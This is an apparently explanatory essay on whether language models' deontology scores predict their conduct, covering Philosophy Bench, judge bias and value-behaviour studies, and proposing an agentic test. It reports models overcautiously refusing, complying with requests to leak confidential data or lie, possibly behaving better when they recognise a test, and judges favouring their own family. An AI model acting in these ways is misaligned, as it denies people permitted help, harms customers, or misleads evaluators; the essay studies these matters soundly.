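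Brady also instructed the models to favour one theory or the other. Deontological instructions made them much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means, while consequentialist instructions had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Safety training that makes models wary of justifications for breaking rules seems a likelier cause than a limit on how far the models could move in the consequentialist direction, though the results do not establish it. Such a limit can't explain the pattern for Opus 4.7 if the effect shows up in compliance, because the model complies with 24 per cent of requests, so its compliance could rise much further than it could fall.

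Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most in response to these instructions. Its deontology score without instructions may therefore poorly predict how it behaves in a company's product, where the developer's instructions come first.

Philosophy Bench does not test whether questionnaire scores predict conduct, because it does not compare the models' responses with their answers to an earlier questionnaire. Its tasks could supply the conduct for such a test, provided that its labels for refusing and complying are accurate.

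### Is refusal a sign of deontology?

A model may refuse because of something like a moral principle, or because its developer trained it to avoid certain requests. The Decoder notes that in Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks for honesty "substantially higher" than typical human standards. Anthropic therefore probably intended Claude's refusals to lie, but as with questionnaire answers, they could still reflect deontological reasoning. It is harder to tell whether the model is following a rule against lying or has a general habit of avoiding anything that looks suspicious.

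One of Brady's results suggests that refusal alone is a poor indicator of deontological reasoning. Gemini refused more often after any moral instruction, including a consequentialist one. Prompts about morality may have made its responses more cautious in general.

Compliance is just as ambiguous. Grok carried out requests with little reflection on their moral side, which sounds more like obedience than a calculation of the best result. A consequentialist might also refuse the vice-president of sales, because leaking the data could harm customers and cost the company their trust. Three kinds of request would help to separate these possibilities:

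- pass confidential data to a charity that would do a lot of good with it;
- pass the same data to a fraudster;
- send a dying patient the frank prognosis that his doctor promised him, although a vague letter would make his last months happier.

| Type of model | Data to the charity | Data to the fraudster | Frank prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Consequentialist | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
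| Obedient | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Overcautious | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A model's response to the first request alone cannot show whether it is deontological or overcautious, or whether it is consequentialist or obedient. The third request is especially important because models tend to prefer inaction, and keeping the promise requires the model to act. A follower of Ross might still withhold the prognosis if disclosing it would cause severe enough distress.

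### Models judging their own relatives

Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the responses by majority vote. Each belongs to one of the tested families. xAI's Grok is the only tested family without a judge, so it alone would not benefit if judges favour answers that resemble their own.

The majority vote limits this bias, since one judge can change a result only when the other two disagree. If the other two disagree on 10 per cent of Claude's responses, a biased Opus 4.7 can move Claude's score by at most 10 percentage points. The bias probably matters more when judges decide whether a model made a moral mistake than when they decide whether it handed over data, because judgements of moral mistakes depend more on the judge's own views. GPT's low error rate therefore needs more checking than Claude's low rate of compliance.

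Majority voting does little to correct biases that all three judges share. If each judge mislabels 10 per cent of responses, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time when they all make the same errors. For example, all three might treat moral language as a sign of deontology, which would lower the scores of GPT models that refuse for the same reasons as Claude but don't use moral language. Human experts could check a sample of the labels, and Brady could recalculate each model family's results without the judge from that family.

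### Stated values and choices

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model's deontology score predicts the model's behavior. The closest research, such as the earlier comparison of sexism scores with reference letters, is about other values and applies to deontology only by analogy.

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract with their judgments of particular acts. It measured the abstract values with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the judgments with 68 short scenarios that each involve one kind of wrong, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an athlete taking a shortcut in a marathon. A respondent who says that fairness matters greatly but sees nothing wrong with either act would count as a hypocrite.

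Nunes and colleagues compared two models' answers on two tests of moral opinion. Each model's answers were reasonably consistent within each test but contradictory between the two, whereas people's answers to the two tests tend to agree. The result suggests that a model's agreement with "Some rules should never be broken" might not even predict its verdicts on broken rules. "Hypocrisy" is a misleading name for this inconsistency because it usually describes people who condemn cheating and then cheat. The study compared only opinions, so a model could answer both tests consistently and still cheat when given the chance.

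In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include benevolence, security, tradition and power. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that express different values. Ten models and 55 Americans answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. Each American saw a smaller set of scenarios, and Huang and colleagues kept the 47 people who passed enough attention checks.

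Respondents' stated values correlated with the values expressed in their chosen actions at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting. Both figures are very uncertain because each correlation compares profiles of only ten values. At that sample size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.41 runs from about −0.30 to 0.83. The available actions may also differ in quality, not just in the values they express. A model that rates pleasure highly might still reject the pleasure-seeking answer to a question about debt because that answer is bad advice.

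More importantly for prediction, the same study found that the models' choices followed almost identical patterns, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If models hardly differ in which values they favour, no questionnaire can do much to predict differences between them. Questionnaires may be more useful for predicting deontological behaviour, since the models in Philosophy Bench did differ in how often they broke duties.

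*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) asked 24 models to rate their own altruism on 15 items. The models also made choices in 17 scenarios. In one, they chose whether a friend with 100 dollars should keep it all or donate it all. The self-ratings, converted to percentages, averaged 77.5 per cent, while the models chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time. The table shows five of the models.

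| Model | Self-rating | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 56% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% |

Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism. But a self-rating of 77.5 per cent is a position on an agreement scale, not a forecast that the models will choose altruistically 77.5 per cent of the time. Scenarios with smaller sacrifices would probably have raised the rate of altruistic choices and closed the gap without any change in the models. The prompts also asked the models to advise a friend, so any sacrifice fell on someone else.

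The correlation between self-ratings and choices avoids the problem of different scales. It was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the self-ratings may have predicted choices fairly well or not at all. Andric acknowledges that 24 models were too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Deontology scores might predict behavior better than these measures because it is clearer what behavior follows from a rule such as "do not lie" than from a commitment to benevolence. They might also predict behavior simply because the same safety training makes a model condemn lying on a questionnaire and refuse to lie at work. That would be enough for a company that only wanted to forecast behavior, but a researcher would still have to show that the scores measured deontology.

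### A direct test of prediction

To test prediction properly, researchers should measure a model's deontological profile before observing its conduct. The profile would have separate scores for promises, honesty and rights, each based on several wordings and on both general principles and particular cases. The researchers would publish their predictions before running the behavioural tasks, so that they could not choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

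In the second stage, the model would work as an agent, using tools such as email and a payment system in a closed environment where nothing it did could affect real people. Nobody would ask it a moral question. Each task would set a duty against a better outcome:

| Duty | Task | Better outcome from breaking the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Spend a donor's gift on the library that the model promised her | A clinic would help more people |
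| Honesty | Order medicine from a supplier who serves emergencies first | Inventing an emergency would get patients treated sooner |
| Rights | Look for people at risk of a disease, using only the records of those who consented | The other records would reveal more people at risk |

Researchers could tell from the computer's log whether the model moved the money, sent the lie or opened the records, so most tasks would not need a judge. They should also vary the size of the benefit and include versions in which breaking the duty makes things worse. Half of the tasks should require the model to act to keep the duty, as the promise to the donor does.

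*Leading models take chilling tradeoffs* describes a precedent for large-scale testing. Researchers from the Technion, Google Research and the University of Zagreb put models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through 2,440 workplace role-play scenarios, each with two options. Choosing an option is still easier than carrying out a task over many steps, during which a model might stop considering the duty altogether.

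The analysis could use logistic regression, which relates the probability p of keeping a duty to several predictors:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bD − cG + dR

Here D is the model's score for that duty, G is the benefit of breaking it, and R is how often the model refuses harmless requests. The constants a, b, c and d are estimated from the data. If b is 0.8, one extra point on D multiplies the odds of keeping the duty by about 2.2, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to 69 per cent. Including R shows whether D predicts anything beyond general caution. Caution should make a model less likely to lie but also less likely to send a promised payment, so researchers should analyse duties to refrain separately from duties to act.

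Researchers should make predictions within each model as well as comparing models, because there are too few independent models for comparisons alone to be enough. If a model's profile ranks keeping promises above honesty, it should take a larger benefit to get the model to break a promise than to tell a lie. If the profile endorses absolute rules, the size of the benefit should not affect whether the model breaks them. A profile that predicted these patterns would be far more informative than one that predicted only which models refuse most often.

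The tasks would still be artificial, and a model that recognised a test might behave better than usual. Researchers could ask the model afterwards whether it thought the situation was real. They could also compare its behaviour in the tasks with anonymised records of ordinary use that they have permission to study.

A smaller version could test people. Participants would complete a deontology scale and, some weeks later, promise to pass ten euros to the next volunteer. They would then learn that they could secretly send the money to a charity that would do more good with it. Several such choices, each small and spread over a few months, would show whether people who say that promises matter are more likely to keep them.
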